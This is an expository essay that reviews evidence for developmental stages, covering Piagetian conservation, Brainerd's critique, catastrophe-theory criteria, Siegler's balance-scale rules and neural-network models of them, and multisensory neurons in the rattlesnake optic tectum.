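The abilities within one of Piaget's stages appear at different ages, although they should appear at about the same time if one structure underlies the whole stage. Piaget himself found that children first realise that changing the shape of a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay, later that it doesn't change the weight, and later still that it doesn't change the volume. He called this unevenness within a stage horizontal décalage, from the French for a gap or lag. Brainerd describes it across the whole concrete-operational stage. In the previous stage, children can already put things in order of size and draw simple inferences from that order. They conserve number and length early in their school years and area much later. They often don't understand class inclusion, for example that a bunch of flowers contains more flowers than roses,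 until the age of the next stage.

The consolidation criterion could allow for this, since a structure might take years to spread from one subject to another, but the single structure would then be very hard to test, because almost any pattern of ages would be compatible with it. A more useful explanation is that the tests differ in other ways. Brainerd notes that children have to know how a pan balance works for the weight test but not for the test of amount. Pascual-Leone and Case could add that the harder tests require children to keep more in mind. These explanations allow predictions about particular tasks, but the predictions require knowing more than the child's stage.

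Children also seem to succeed earlier when the task is simpler or makes more sense to them. In the usual conservation test, an adult asks whether two amounts are equal, deliberately changes one of them and asks again. A child could reasonably conclude that the adult expects a different answer. In the 1970s, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty teddy" disturb one of two rows of counters, as if by accident, and many more children said the numbers were still equal. If these children already understood conservation, the standard test had understated their ability.

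But the teddy may have made the test too easy. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye later had the teddy actually add or remove a counter, and children often failed to notice that the number had changed. Some of the children who had said "the same" may have been watching the teddy instead of the counters. Even if the early successes are genuine, they challenge Piaget's ages more than his sequence. They would contradict the sequence only if they showed that children understand conservation before they have the abilities it supposedly integrates.

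Siegler's overlapping waves theory holds that a child has several ways of thinking at a time. In a study published in 1989, he and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds addition problems over eleven weeks. Most of the children discovered how to count on from the larger number, but they kept using older methods such as counting everything. Averages by age hide this, because the average can shift gradually from one method to the other whether each child switches once or uses both for months.

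Stage theorists can answer that children should mix strategies while they are moving between stages. In a model by John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill, described by van der Maas and Molenaar, children fail every item at first, then become inconsistent, then succeed more often with fewer lapses, and finally succeed almost always. A reanalysis of earlier conservation data supported this pattern. The answer is plausible for conservation, where the old method gives wrong answers and children have a reason to abandon it. It works less well for arithmetic, where counting still gives the right answer. Adults who recall most products still calculate some of them, so their mix of strategies is probably not a sign that they are moving between stages.

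### Brainerd's objection to fixed sequences

We might learn nothing about children's minds even from a perfectly fixed sequence of skills. If skill B consists of skill A plus something else, children may have neither skill, A alone or both, but never B alone. Any valid test of B also tests A, so A has to come first in every culture. Brainerd calls this a measurement sequence. His standard example is addition and multiplication, and he adds that nobody learns to differentiate polynomials before learning to multiply. He says we still have to explain how children learn each skill, but not why they learn them in that order.

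Many of Piaget's sequences look like this. In his account of number, children first can't match the items of two sets one to one, then can match them but think the match is lost when one set is spread out, and finally know that the match survives. A child can't know that a match survives before being able to make one. In terms of the three conditions, Brainerd argues that when the tests themselves meet the definition condition, the order of acquisition follows automatically and isn't evidence of anything else.

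In a commentary, Berndt identified a weakness in Brainerd's example that children must know how to add in order to multiply. A child could memorise the times tables before learning to add, and so learn multiplication first. Whether B contains A therefore depends partly on how children do B, which logic can't settle. Berndt also pointed out that children might acquire A and B at the same time, which would count against two separate stages, and that one measurement sequence doesn't make every sequence trivial.

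Pascual-Leone similarly argued that such sequences depend on theories of how people perform the tasks, and that a good theory should also predict the age at which children in a given culture master each task. For example, even if counting obviously comes before adding, we can't deduce from that order whether the gap will be one year or three.

Brainerd's response was to widen the attack. Some children have a skill and fail the test, while others lack it and pass. If P is the proportion of children who have the skill, f the chance that a child who has it fails and g the chance that a child who lacks it passes, the proportion who pass is

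P(1 − f) + (1 − P)g

Suppose 60% of a group of children have each of two skills. With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, 62% pass the first test. If the second test is stricter, with f = 0.4 and g = 0.05, only 38% pass it. The first skill seems to come earlier, although just as many children have the second. Researchers rarely know f and g, so Brainerd concludes that comparing pass rates can neither establish a sequence nor refute one. Piaget's supporters and critics had already blamed each other's tests for such errors. Piaget's colleagues in Geneva asked children to justify their answers, which may fail some who understand, while many North American researchers accepted the answer alone, which may pass some who don't.

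This is a strong argument against relying on pass rates, but an experiment that delays one group's practice on A avoids much of the problem. Both groups take the same test of B, so the test's errors should be roughly the same for both and can't easily explain a difference between them.

Brainerd also objected to explaining behaviour by stages. Saying that a baby sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage explains nothing unless one can identify the stage without looking for thumb-sucking. Brainerd contrasted this with the stages of movement in salamander embryos, where a biologist can examine the nervous system separately from the swimming. Berndt replied that a general description can explain a particular case by bringing it under a law. This is fair if the description predicts something new, such as which other problems a child will solve, but décalage makes such predictions unreliable.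 Brainerd's article appeared with dozens of commentaries, but eight years later Mounoud (1986) remarked in *Similarities Between Developmental Sequences at Different Age Periods* that it hadn't ended the argument. In the early 2000s, *Developmental Transitions* described Piaget's theory as out of favour but still the most ambitious attempt to explain cognitive development.

### How to recognise a genuine jump

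Brainerd thought that spurts would be real evidence for stages, but the data he reviewed showed smooth, gradual change. One commentator objected that most of the data came from testing different children at different ages. Averages from such data can't show whether individual children change suddenly. If every child began to conserve overnight, but at ages spread evenly between five and eight, the proportion who conserve would still rise steadily, by a third of all the children each year.

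Van der Maas and Molenaar proposed criteria based on catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change abruptly when the forces acting on them change gradually. Their model, the cusp, describes the possible resting states of a system by the equation

Z³ − YZ − X = 0

Z is the behaviour, such as a score on a conservation test, with negative values for scores below the middle of the scale. X moves the behaviour up or down, and Y determines whether it changes smoothly or suddenly. If Y is zero or negative, each value of X has only one value of Z, so the behaviour never jumps.

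Now suppose Y = 3. As X slowly increases from a low value, Z rises to −1. When X passes 2, the lower state disappears and Z jumps to 2. If X then falls, Z declines to 1 and jumps down to −2 only when X passes −2. While X is between −2 and 2, the system can be in either the upper or the lower state, depending on which one it was in before. The equation also has a third solution between these two, but it is unstable, like a ball balanced on top of a hill.

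A genuine jump should therefore leave several signs, which the physicist Robert Gilmore called catastrophe flags. Four of them matter most here:

- Two-peaked scores: most children score either low or high.
- Few intermediate scores: a child can't remain in the unstable middle state.
- Sudden change: a small change in the underlying causes produces a large change in behaviour.
- Hysteresis: the switch upwards happens at a different point from the switch back down.

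Van der Maas and Molenaar's best evidence on conservation is for the first two signs. Peter Bentler had tested 560 children aged four to eight, and their scores formed two clear peaks. Bentler took this as evidence against stages because he had expected three peaks, one each for Piaget's nonconservers, partial conservers and conservers. Van der Maas and Molenaar reply that partial conservers are moving between two ways of answering and have no third way of their own, so the theory should predict two peaks.

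Conservation is a convenient test because, on questions with two possible answers, a child who guesses gets about half right, while one who always judges by height gets nearly all of them wrong. In the cusp model, children in transition have strong tendencies towards both the misleading method and the correct one, so they should score either well below or well above half. A child for whom both tendencies are weak will answer by irrelevant methods and score about half, and could even become a conserver without a sudden jump.

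Two peaks are still not enough to show a jump, as van der Maas and Molenaar recognise. If children improve quickly but smoothly, a researcher who tests each of them once will find few with intermediate scores. The peaks may also arise because the questions are so similar that a child who can answer one can answer most of them. To tell a jump from rapid but smooth improvement, researchers have to test the same children often and look for the other signs.

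Hysteresis would be the most revealing sign, because a rapid improvement alone doesn't produce it. But to test for it, researchers would have to raise and lower the causes of conservation, and they can't lower a child's age. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggest cognitive capacity and the visual prominence of misleading cues as possible causes, and the second is at least easy to vary. Researchers could gradually increase the difference in height between two glasses, then decrease it, and see whether a child changes her answer at the same point both times. If she does, there could still be a jump, since some systems switch as soon as another state becomes more stable, before the old one disappears.

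The model also predicts that children near a transition will respond strongly to a little teaching, while others will hardly respond. As evidence, Van der Maas and Molenaar cite a study in which Ruth Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow identified transitional children by mismatches between their gestures and their spoken explanations. These children were especially sensitive to training. A low score before training can't distinguish them from stable nonconservers, so a successful lesson doesn't refute stages. However, researchers need to identify the transitional children in advance, as Church and Goldin-Meadow did, or any result would fit the theory.

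Van der Maas and Molenaar argue, in response to Brainerd, that a jump produced by gradual causes reflects a reorganisation within the child, so stage transitions can serve as explanations. But they admit that their model doesn't explain where the new strategies come from or why children conserve some quantities before others. The model covers one transition at a time, and in 1992 they had not yet applied it to real data.

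The model also doesn't represent hierarchy. Its best-known earlier application is to a dog that is both frightened and angry. The dog flees until it is very angry, then suddenly attacks, and goes on attacking after its anger has partly subsided. Its behaviour changes suddenly and shows hysteresis, but attacking isn't built out of fleeing. Evidence of a jump from nonconservation to conservation would likewise not show whether the child's new judgement uses the old comparisons of height and width.

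## The balance scale: children's rules and networks trained on them

The balance scale is a good test case because psychologists have written out the rules children seem to follow on it, and modellers have trained networks on the same problems. Inhelder and Piaget used the task to study how adolescents reason. A beam with evenly spaced pegs on both sides rests on a pivot. The experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or balance.

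The beam tips toward the side with the larger torque, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot. With w_L weights at distance d_L on the left and w_R weights at distance d_R on the right, the beam tips left if w_L × d_L is larger than w_R × d_R, tips right if it is smaller, and balances if the two are equal.

### Siegler's four rules

In 1976, Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules:

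- Rule I: compare the weights and ignore the distances.
- Rule II: compare the weights, and compare the distances only if the weights are equal.
- Rule III: compare both, but guess or muddle through if one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- Rule IV: compare both, and work out the torques if they conflict.

Suppose there are four weights on the second peg on the left and three on the third peg on the right. A child using Rule I says the left side will fall, because four is more than three. A child using Rule II says the same, because she considers distance only when the weights are equal. A child using Rule III notices that the weights on the right are further out but can't resolve the conflict between weight and distance. A child using Rule IV calculates 4 × 2 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9 and correctly says that the right side will fall. A child might instead add weight and distance,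 get 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 + 3 = 6, and expect the beam to balance. Adding is not one of Siegler's rules, though it often gives the right answer.

One answer isn't enough to identify a child's rule, so Siegler used six types of problem. The table shows how many problems of each type a child should get right under each rule, assuming she guesses among the three possible answers when Rule III doesn't give one.

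| Problem type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance: weights and distances both equal | All | All | All | All |
| Weight: only the weights differ | All | All | All | All |
| Distance: only the distances differ | None | All | All | All |
| Conflict-weight: the side with more weight falls | All | All | A third | All |
| Conflict-distance: the side with more distance falls | None | None | A third | All |
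| Conflict-balance: the torques are equal | None | None | A third | All |

Siegler assigned a child to a rule if at least 80% of the child's answers matched it. Leite (2018) objects in her Porto doctoral thesis, *Foundation of a Hierarchical Stacked Neural Network model for Simulating Cognitive Development*, that this threshold is arbitrary and leaves some children without a rule. She also holds that performance should dip at every stage transition, whereas on the balance scale it dips only between Rules II and III. But the table shows why there is only one dip. Children using Rules I and II get conflict-weight problems right because they ignore distance when the weights differ, and they do worse on these problems once they start to consider it.

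As written, Rule II meets the three conditions for a higher-order action. It includes the comparison of weights from Rule I and uses the result to decide whether to compare distances. The order of the comparisons also matters, because a child who compared distances first, and weights only when the distances were equal, would say that the beam in the example tips right. Whether Rule IV meets the conditions is less clear, because a child might multiply only after finding that weight and distance conflict, or might always multiply without first comparing weights. Both methods give the same answers, so a child's answers can't show whether Rule IV is built on the earlier rules.

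### Evidence from children

In Siegler's 1976 study, most five-year-olds used Rule I, and few teenagers had reached Rule IV. *Developmental Transitions* describes training experiments from the same year, in which Siegler gave feedback to five- and eight-year-olds who were using Rule I. After feedback on distance problems, children of both ages usually moved to Rule II. Feedback on weight problems, which Rule I already solves, changed nothing. Feedback on conflict problems helped only the eight-year-olds, who often moved to Rule III.

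Siegler suspected that the five-year-olds were not noticing the distances. He briefly showed children an arrangement and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Eight-year-olds tended to put the right number of weights on the right pegs, while five-year-olds put the right number on the wrong pegs. He then taught some five-year-olds to notice distance, and these children did benefit from conflict problems.

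Siegler's experiment is better evidence for a prerequisite than a typical order of acquisition is, because he supplied the missing ability and children could then learn the next step. But that ability was noticing distance, not using Rule II, so the experiment doesn't show that a child has to go through the rules one by one.

The 80% criterion also can't establish that the rules exist, because the researcher chooses them before looking at the answers. Latent-class analysis avoids this by letting the answers determine the groups. It assumes that each child belongs to one of several unobserved classes, and that within a class, getting one problem right makes no difference to the chance of getting another right. If π_k is the proportion of children in class k and p_jk is the chance that a child in that class solves problem j, the probability of a whole pattern of answers is

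Σ_k π_k ∏_j p_jk^(x_j) (1 − p_jk)^(1 − x_j)

where x_j is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The analyst finds the values that fit the data best and compares solutions with different numbers of classes. If some children really use Rule I, one class should have p close to 1 on conflict-weight problems and close to 0 on distance problems.

In a 2002 study, Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas applied this method to 805 people aged 5 to 19. They concluded that children use rules, which differ by age, but that some children use them inconsistently. Their account of development included both sudden and gradual transitions. In a 2001 study, they had tested the step from Rule I to Rule II for the signs of a genuine jump that van der Maas had proposed for conservation. They reported evidence of a sudden change, including hysteresis in some children when the difference in distance first grew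 and then shrank. The best evidence for a jump is therefore limited to the step at which children add a second comparison, and doesn't cover the step at which they begin to multiply.

The rules also don't explain the torque-difference effect, in which people find problems easier when the torques on the two sides are very different. A child who strictly followed Rule I would consider only which side had more weights, not how many more. Networks show the effect without any added mechanism because they work with quantities.

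### McClelland's network

James McClelland trained the first well-known network on this task in 1989, using gradient descent. Some of its hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, received only the weights on the two sides, and others received only the distances, with the two kinds of information combined at the output. McClelland built in this separation, so the network did not have to learn to distinguish weight from distance.

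He also gave the network extra practice on problems with equal distances, reasoning that children often lift different numbers of objects but rarely place them at different distances from a pivot. This choice matters for whether the network learns about weight or distance first. Exchanging weight and distance leaves the torque unchanged, so the arithmetic doesn't make weight easier to learn. Any advantage for weight has to come from the learner's experience or the way the problem is presented.

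In 1995, McClelland replaced the distances in the network's input with the positions of the weights and the pivot, so the network had to relate two positions to find a distance. According to Leite, the network then learned about weight first without extra practice, but its use of Rule II was very unstable.

According to *Developmental Transitions*, by Thomas Shultz, who developed a rival model, the 1989 network went through Rules I, II and III, then alternated between Rules III and IV without settling on either. Some researchers defended such models by arguing that many people never reach Rule IV either. Shultz replied that some people do, and that a complete model has to explain them.

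McClelland and Jenkins later simulated Siegler's training experiment with a network. They used the network after 20 rounds of training to represent five-year-olds and after 40 rounds to represent eight-year-olds, then gave both versions extra conflict problems. The older network soon moved to Rule II, but the younger one did not. In the older network, the connections carrying distance had already become stronger, though not by enough to affect its answers. A network can therefore change gradually before its behaviour shows it. The simulation matched the children only partly, since Siegler's eight-year-olds often went on to Rule III.

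### Shultz's growing networks

Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) used cascade-correlation, the method that adds units during training. Their networks began with four inputs, for the weight and distance on each side, and no hidden units. Before each addition, the program trained several candidate units so that their activity varied with the remaining error. It then added the best one and froze that unit's incoming connection weights.

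The networks added between one and three hidden units. The training set started with 100 of the 625 possible problems with up to five weights on up to five pegs. It grew by one problem in each round of training the connections to the outputs. Like McClelland's training set, it strongly favoured problems with equal distances. The researchers tested the networks on 24 problems, four of each of Siegler's types, and applied Siegler's method to the answers.

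Eleven of the 16 networks went through all four rules in order. Two others stopped at Rule III and one at Rule II. Another skipped Rule III but reached Rule IV, and the last also skipped Rule III and reached Rule IV, then fell back to Rules III and II. Networks often switched back and forth between neighbouring rules before settling on the more advanced one. Siegler saw similar switching when he followed children closely in other tasks, but the balance-scale studies tested different children at different ages, so they can't show whether individual children skip rules.

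Without the bias towards equal distances in the training problems, the networks skipped Rules I and II and went straight to Rule III. Removing this bias is close to the test of withholding practice on a part. In these networks, Rules I and II are not prerequisites for Rule III, and they come first only because the training problems favour weight.

Schmidt and Ling (1996) reproduced the same sequence with C4.5, a program that builds a decision tree from examples and has no network. They had to give it some comparisons ready-made, such as which side has more weight. They also listed weight before distance, because the program breaks ties in favour of whatever comes first, and they made the tree deeper over 100 runs. Reproducing Siegler's sequence is weak evidence about how children think, because a network and a decision tree can both do it, and in both cases the modellers had arranged for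 weight to come first.

### Multiplying or adding?

Shultz's networks passed Siegler's test for Rule IV. But in 2007, Philip Quinlan, van der Maas, Jansen and colleagues used latent-class analysis on networks of this kind and argued that the networks had not learned the torque rule, which compares the torques on the two sides, and that they followed some rules children don't use. Shultz and Yoshio Takane replied that the analysis tends to find small, unreliable classes. On the torque rule, they suggested only that simple extensions of the model should be able to learn it.

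The question is hard to settle from test scores because adding works almost as well as multiplying. A network that compared w + d on the two sides would get 573 of the 625 problems right, or 92%. The 52 exceptions are all conflict problems, like the one with four weights on the second peg and three on the third. A good test should therefore concentrate on these exceptions.

Leite describes two later attempts to get networks to reach Rule IV. Reyes and colleagues (1997) used units that multiply their inputs instead of adding them. Dandurand and Shultz (2009) gave the network a torque function to use. Both attempts solved the problem, but they built in the multiplication that people have to learn.

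A network that gets every problem right may still not be multiplying weight by distance. The product w_L × d_L is larger than w_R × d_R exactly when log w_L + log d_L is larger than log w_R + log d_R. If the hidden units convert each number into something like its logarithm, the output could therefore get every problem right by adding. In the example, using logarithms to base 2, the left side gives 2 + 1 = 3 and the right side gives about 1.58 + 1.58 = 3.17, so the right side falls. McClelland's network is well suited to this method because it has separate units for weight and distance.

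To find out which method a network uses, a researcher could look for a component that represents the left torque and change its value from 8 to 10. If the network compares torques, its prediction should switch from right to left. Harder problems with weights on two pegs on each side would also help, because the torque on each side is then a sum of two products, and adding the logarithms of the weights and distances no longer gives the answer.

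### Patents for one network per stage

The balance-scale modellers hoped that stages would appear during training. In the US patent *Intelligent Control with Hierarchical Stacked Neural Networks* (2014), which continues an application from 2002, Commons and White propose building the stages into the system. An engineer first works out the task's order of hierarchical complexity. The system has a separate network for each order it needs, and each network's output is the input to the next. Training starts with the lowest network and proceeds upwards, and no order can be skipped.

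One of their examples is a system that uses a store's cameras to detect shoplifting. The first network detects changes in light that suggest a moving object, and passes on the position and size of the changed area. The second tracks objects through the store. The fifth and last tracks which items a person has and whether those items go through the checkout before the person reaches the exit. Another system directs phone calls. It groups words into segments of speech, maps words to topics, finds relations between pairs of topics and chooses a department.

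In such a stack, the engineer connects the lower network's output to the higher network and sets the training schedule so that the lower one learns first. The patent therefore specifies an organisation and an order of learning, but it doesn't show that a learner would arrive at either on its own. The wiring also doesn't guarantee that a higher network makes good use of what it receives.

Commons and White also allow higher networks to send feedback that adjusts the weights of lower ones. This could make the lower networks more accurate, but it could also change the skills they learned earlier. An engineer would need to test those skills again after training the higher networks.

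The patent makes the much larger claims that these networks make complex decisions in the same way as the human brain, and that a stack could exceed human abilities because it can have any number of orders. It describes how each network in the shoplifting and telephone systems should work, but reports no results on how well a working system performed. The claim about the brain rests on the authors' theory of development. Showing that the stack is useful at all would require comparing it with a single network of similar size.

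### Leite's argument that networks do not develop

Sofia Leite's thesis, which Commons co-supervised, did test networks. Leite distinguishes learning, which is continuous and replaces poor responses with better ones, from development, which is discontinuous and cumulative. People who have reached a higher stage can therefore still use the simpler methods of a lower one. She argues that ordinary networks learn but don't develop, because their weights change gradually and each new pattern of weights overwrites the last.

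The first half of this argument is weak, because gradual changes in connection weights can produce sudden changes in performance, just as gradual causes produce a jump in van der Maas's cusp model. The overwriting is a more serious problem, since training on new tasks can destroy earlier skills. But a network that replaces Rule I with Rule IV loses only its earlier method and still gets the weight problems right.

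Leite also applies the objection to networks that grow. She says that all the weights change when such a network adds a unit, but in cascade-correlation the incoming weights of earlier hidden units stay fixed. The connections to the outputs do change, however, and the added units stay active on easy problems. She proposes a separate network, or stack, for each order of complexity. The order of the problem would determine which network responds, so learning a harder task could not damage the network for an easier one.

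### A test of hierarchical integration

Commons and many other stage theorists hold that a higher stage works on the results of the stage below. Leite calls this hierarchical integration, and she tested it by training one network on problems in which only the weights differed and another on problems in which only the distances differed. Each network learned its problems perfectly with one hidden unit and output left, balance or right.

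She then trained four versions of a second-stage network on problems in which both weights and distances differed:

- Given only the two verdicts, the network got about 52% of the test problems right.
- Given the verdicts and the sum of weight and distance on each side, it got 92.5% right after 32,147 training steps.
- Given only the two sums, it also got 92.5% right, but after 2,262 steps.
- Given the products of weight and distance, it got all the problems that require multiplication right.

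In Leite's view, a higher stage reorganises the original inputs with a more complex operation. She concluded that hierarchical integration does not explain stage transitions.

The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the verdicts leave out information that the second network needs. With four weights at distance two against three at distance three, the weight verdict is left, the distance verdict is right, and the beam tips right. With five weights at distance two against one at distance three, the verdicts are the same, but the torques are 10 and 3, so the beam tips left. No network given only the verdicts can distinguish these two problems. In Commons's example of 3 × (4 + 1), by contrast, the addition passes on the number 5 itself.

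By Commons's account, the sums and products are also results of lower-order actions. The last two networks could therefore count as examples of successful integration, except that Leite did the adding and multiplying for them. The network that received products only had to compare two numbers. Commons and White's shoplifting system passes on positions and sizes as well, so Leite's result with verdicts doesn't rule that system out.

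The score of 52% is also surprisingly low. Leite's counts suggest that weight and distance pointed the same way in about half of the 8,100 problems. A network could have got these right by following the verdicts and reached about 75% overall by guessing the rest. The missing information can't explain a score this low, so something else may have gone wrong in the coding or the training.

She also infers that the second network ignored the verdicts because it gave them nearly equal weights, 1.268 and 1.238. But with equal weights, the unit adds the two verdicts, so they cancel out when they conflict and reinforce each other when they agree. The comparison of training steps is better evidence that the verdicts did not help once the sums were available.

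### Leite's four experiments

In the main experiments, Leite trained separate networks on what she takes to be successive orders: comparing weights or distances alone (concrete), adding them (abstract), multiplying them (formal), and combining adding and multiplying (systematic). These are orders 8 to 11 in the older numbering. She varied the number of hidden units and looked for the simplest network that did well on each type of problem.

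The first experiment used one group of weights on each side, with weights and distances from 1 to 20. The second used two groups on each side, with values from 1 to 5. The third varied the network's connections, for example by linking the inputs directly to later layers as well as to the first. In the fourth, the network for each order started with the trained connection weights of the network below it. The table gives some of her best results. Where it lists two numbers of units, the network had two hidden layers. The averages are over 20 runs from random starting connection weights.

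| Experiment | Type of problem | Hidden units | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparing, adding | 1 | 100% | Not given |
| 1 | Multiplying | 19 and 11 | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| 2 | Comparing, adding | 1 | 100% | Not given |
| 2 | Multiplying | 12 | 100% | Not given |
| 2 | Combining | 17 and 13 | 92.9% | 67.7% |
| 3 | Multiplying | 1 and 4 | 100% | Not given |
| 3 | Combining | 12 and 1 | 96.2% | 56.6% |
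| 4 | Multiplying | 9 | 98.7% | Not given |
| 4 | Combining | 9 and 4 | 97.4% | Not given |

The first experiment gave the clearest result. The hidden unit of the weight network multiplied the two weights by about 5.7 and −5.8 and almost ignored the distances. The hidden unit of the distance network multiplied the distances by about 6.3 and −6.3 and ignored the weights. In the adding network, all four multipliers were about 4.1 in size, positive for one side and negative for the other. This network looks like a combination of the first two, although Leite trained all three separately.

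From this she distinguishes two kinds of transition. In a memory-based transition, such as from comparing to adding, the network takes more quantities into account but needs no additional units. In an operation-based transition, such as from adding to multiplying, it needs more units or layers because the operation changes. She suggests that operation-based transitions mark the beginning of formal reasoning in humans.

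She cautions that the step to adding may look easy only because units in a network already add their inputs. Units that multiplied their inputs might make the other step look easy. The difference between the two transitions may therefore reflect the components of artificial networks rather than a difference between children's stages.

Leite's main example of an operation-based transition, the step from adding problems to multiplying problems, also conflicts with Commons's theory. That theory puts adding and multiplying at the same order, so under it this step is not a change of order. The multiplying problems were harder for the networks, but this doesn't show that these problems belong to a higher order.

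There are also reasons to be cautious about the scores. Leite chose among many designs, sometimes by inspecting the results by eye. In the third experiment, each test set apparently had only 78 problems, so one more correct answer adds 1.3 percentage points. The best network on the combining problems got 75 of them right, but networks of that design averaged only 56.6%, compared with about a third for guessing. One printed example of a multiplying problem also has the wrong answer. It has three weights at distance 6 and one at distance 18, and the answer is given as tipping, but both torques are 18, so the scale should balance.

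Only the fourth experiment tests whether a higher network can be built from a lower one. On the combining problems, two networks of the same design scored 97.4% and 96.2% when they started from inherited weights, compared with 91.0% for that design in the third experiment. A network of another design scored 87.2% with inherited weights, down from 92.3%. Each of these differences amounts to four or five problems. When Leite kept the inherited weights fixed, the three networks scored 85.9%, 91.0% and 85.9%.

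She calls this structural integration, because the higher network reuses the structure of the lower one instead of its outputs. It shows that reuse is possible, but the networks for multiplying had already reached 100% without it, so the lower network was not a prerequisite. The larger networks have room for the smaller ones, but so does any network with enough units in each layer, so this is not evidence of a prerequisite either.

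Reusing weights also doesn't satisfy the organisation condition on its own, because the higher network starts as a partial copy of the lower one and doesn't use the lower network to solve part of the problem. Keeping the old network separately would protect the earlier skill, but the system would then need a way to identify the order of a new problem and choose the right network. In the experiments, Leite sorted the problems by order herself before training.

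## The rattlesnake's optic tectum

McClelland, Shultz and Leite all chose what information each part of their networks could receive. Nobody designed the wiring of a rattlesnake's brain, but its heat and sight inputs are easy to separate because an experimenter can stimulate either sense without the other. Both senses send signals to the optic tectum, a layered structure in the midbrain that maps the space around the animal and helps turn it towards things of interest. In mammals, the same structure is called the superior colliculus. A few cells in the snake's tectum respond well only when heat and light arrive together, which makes them candidates for the smallest possible higher-order action.

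### How heat and light reach the same cells

Rattlesnakes are pit vipers, which have a heat-sensing pit on each side of the face. *Sensory processing in the infrared pathway of the western diamondback rattlesnake* (Bothe, 2018) describes the route from the pit to the brain. A membrane about 0.015 mm thick spans the pit, with air on both sides, so even a little infrared radiation warms it. By one estimate, its nerve fibres react to a change of 0.003 to 0.005 °C. Like a pinhole camera, the pit projects a rough, inverted image of warm objects onto the membrane.

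The nerve endings in the membrane belong to the trigeminal nerve, which serves the face. They send signals to the LTTD, a nucleus (cluster of nerve cells) in the hindbrain. The LTTD sends signals to a second nucleus on the same side, the RC, which sends them to the tectum on the opposite side of the brain. Each eye also sends signals to the opposite tectum, so the left tectum receives signals from both the right eye and the right pit.

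This pathway may have fewer levels than steps, because a nucleus that only passes signals on adds a step but not a level. Boas and pythons sense infrared without an RC, and their LTTD sends signals directly to the opposite tectum. In rattlesnakes, though, the LTTD and RC seem to do different things. Bothe and colleagues reported in 2019 that two "hierarchically connected" hindbrain nuclei carry out two calculations, one that sharpens the contrast of the infrared image and one that extracts the direction of movement. If the second calculation uses the sharpened image, the heat signal goes through two levels before it is combined with signals from the eyes.

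In *Anatomical and physiological localization of visual and infrared cell layers*, Kass, Loop and Hartline (1978) looked for where vision and infrared sensing meet in the tectum. They made 48 small lesions in the brains of pit vipers and compared the positions of the lesions with the depths of 251 recordings. In *Merging of Modalities in the Optic Tectum*, Hartline, Kass and Loop (1978) found that the infrared layer lies under the visual one. Each layer contains a map of space, but the two maps don't quite line up.

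### Six types of cell

In *Integration of Visual and Infrared Information in Bimodal Neurons* (1981), Newman and Hartline recorded from 196 cells in the tectum of lightly anaesthetised rattlesnakes. They compared each cell's responses to an infrared stimulus, a visual stimulus and both at once. Both senses affected the responses of 103 cells, which they sorted into six types.

| Type | Number of cells | Infrared alone | Light alone | Both |
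|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 25 | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| AND | 3 | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Responds |
| Infrared-enhanced visual | 15 | Little or nothing | Responds | Responds much more |
| Visual-enhanced infrared | 27 | Responds | Little or nothing | Responds much more |
| Infrared-depressed visual | 17 | Little or nothing | Responds | Responds much less |
| Visual-depressed infrared | 16 | Responds | Little or nothing | Responds much less |

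One OR cell produced 6.0 spikes (the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells send) to infrared, 12.4 to light and 17.6 to both. The response to both was close to the sum of the other two, 18.4, so this cell roughly added its inputs. The 75 enhanced and depressed cells are more interesting because one sense has little or no effect by itself but greatly changes the response to the other. The AND cells are the clearest examples of a response that needs both parts, but there are only three, and Newman and Hartline write that they "do not respond well" to one sense alone, so they may still respond weakly to it.

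Newman and Hartline suggested that these cells help a snake to recognise prey. A mouse in daylight is visible and warm, while a frog is visible but about as cool as its surroundings. An infrared-enhanced visual cell should respond more to the mouse, and an infrared-depressed visual cell more to the frog. Comparing the two cells' responses would let the snake tell which animal it was facing.

### How little a cell needs to do this

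A single unit in an artificial neural network can produce all these types of response. Let x be the strength of the infrared signal and y the strength of the light, each 10 when the stimulus is present and 0 when it is absent. Let f turn negative numbers into zero. The spike counts in this table are illustrative and don't come from recordings.

| Type | Calculation | Infrared alone | Light alone | Both |
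|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | f(x + y) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| AND | f(x + y − 10) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Infrared-enhanced visual | f(x + 2y − 10) | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Infrared-depressed visual | f(y − x/2) | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The OR and AND cells differ only in that the AND cell subtracts 10, which acts as a threshold. A cell could therefore change from one type to the other because the signals became stronger or weaker, without any change in its connections.

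This happens in the tectum of the lamprey, a jawless fish that senses electric fields as well as light. Kardamakis, Pérez-Fernández and Grillner (2016), in *Spatiotemporal interplay between multisensory excitation and recruited inhibition*, stimulated the two nerve pathways with small electric currents while recording from single cells. They first set the current just strong enough for either pathway alone to make a cell fire, so the cell behaved like an OR cell. When they reduced the current to 70% of that strength, the six cells they tested fired only if both pathways were active, so the same cells now behaved like AND cells. In three cells they also used a drug to block inhibition, the signals by which nerve cells suppress one another. These cells then fired rapidly even when only one pathway carried the weaker current.

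The three AND cells in the rattlesnake may therefore not be a separate type. Some of them might have responded to heat or light alone if the stimulus had been warmer or brighter.

*Image Fusion Method Based on Snake Visual Imaging Mechanism and PCNN* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses formulas for the snake's cells to merge infrared and ordinary photographs. Its AND formula multiplies the weaker of the two signals by a number above 0.5 and the stronger by a number below 0.5, then adds the results. With 0.7 and 0.3, one signal of 10 gives 3 and two give 10, which matches a cell that responds poorly to one sense alone. But the formula for an infrared-depressed visual cell, y × log(x + 1), gives zero when there is no infrared, although such a cell should respond best to light alone. The method needs no training because its designers specified the whole arrangement, so it can't help explain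 how that arrangement arises in a snake.

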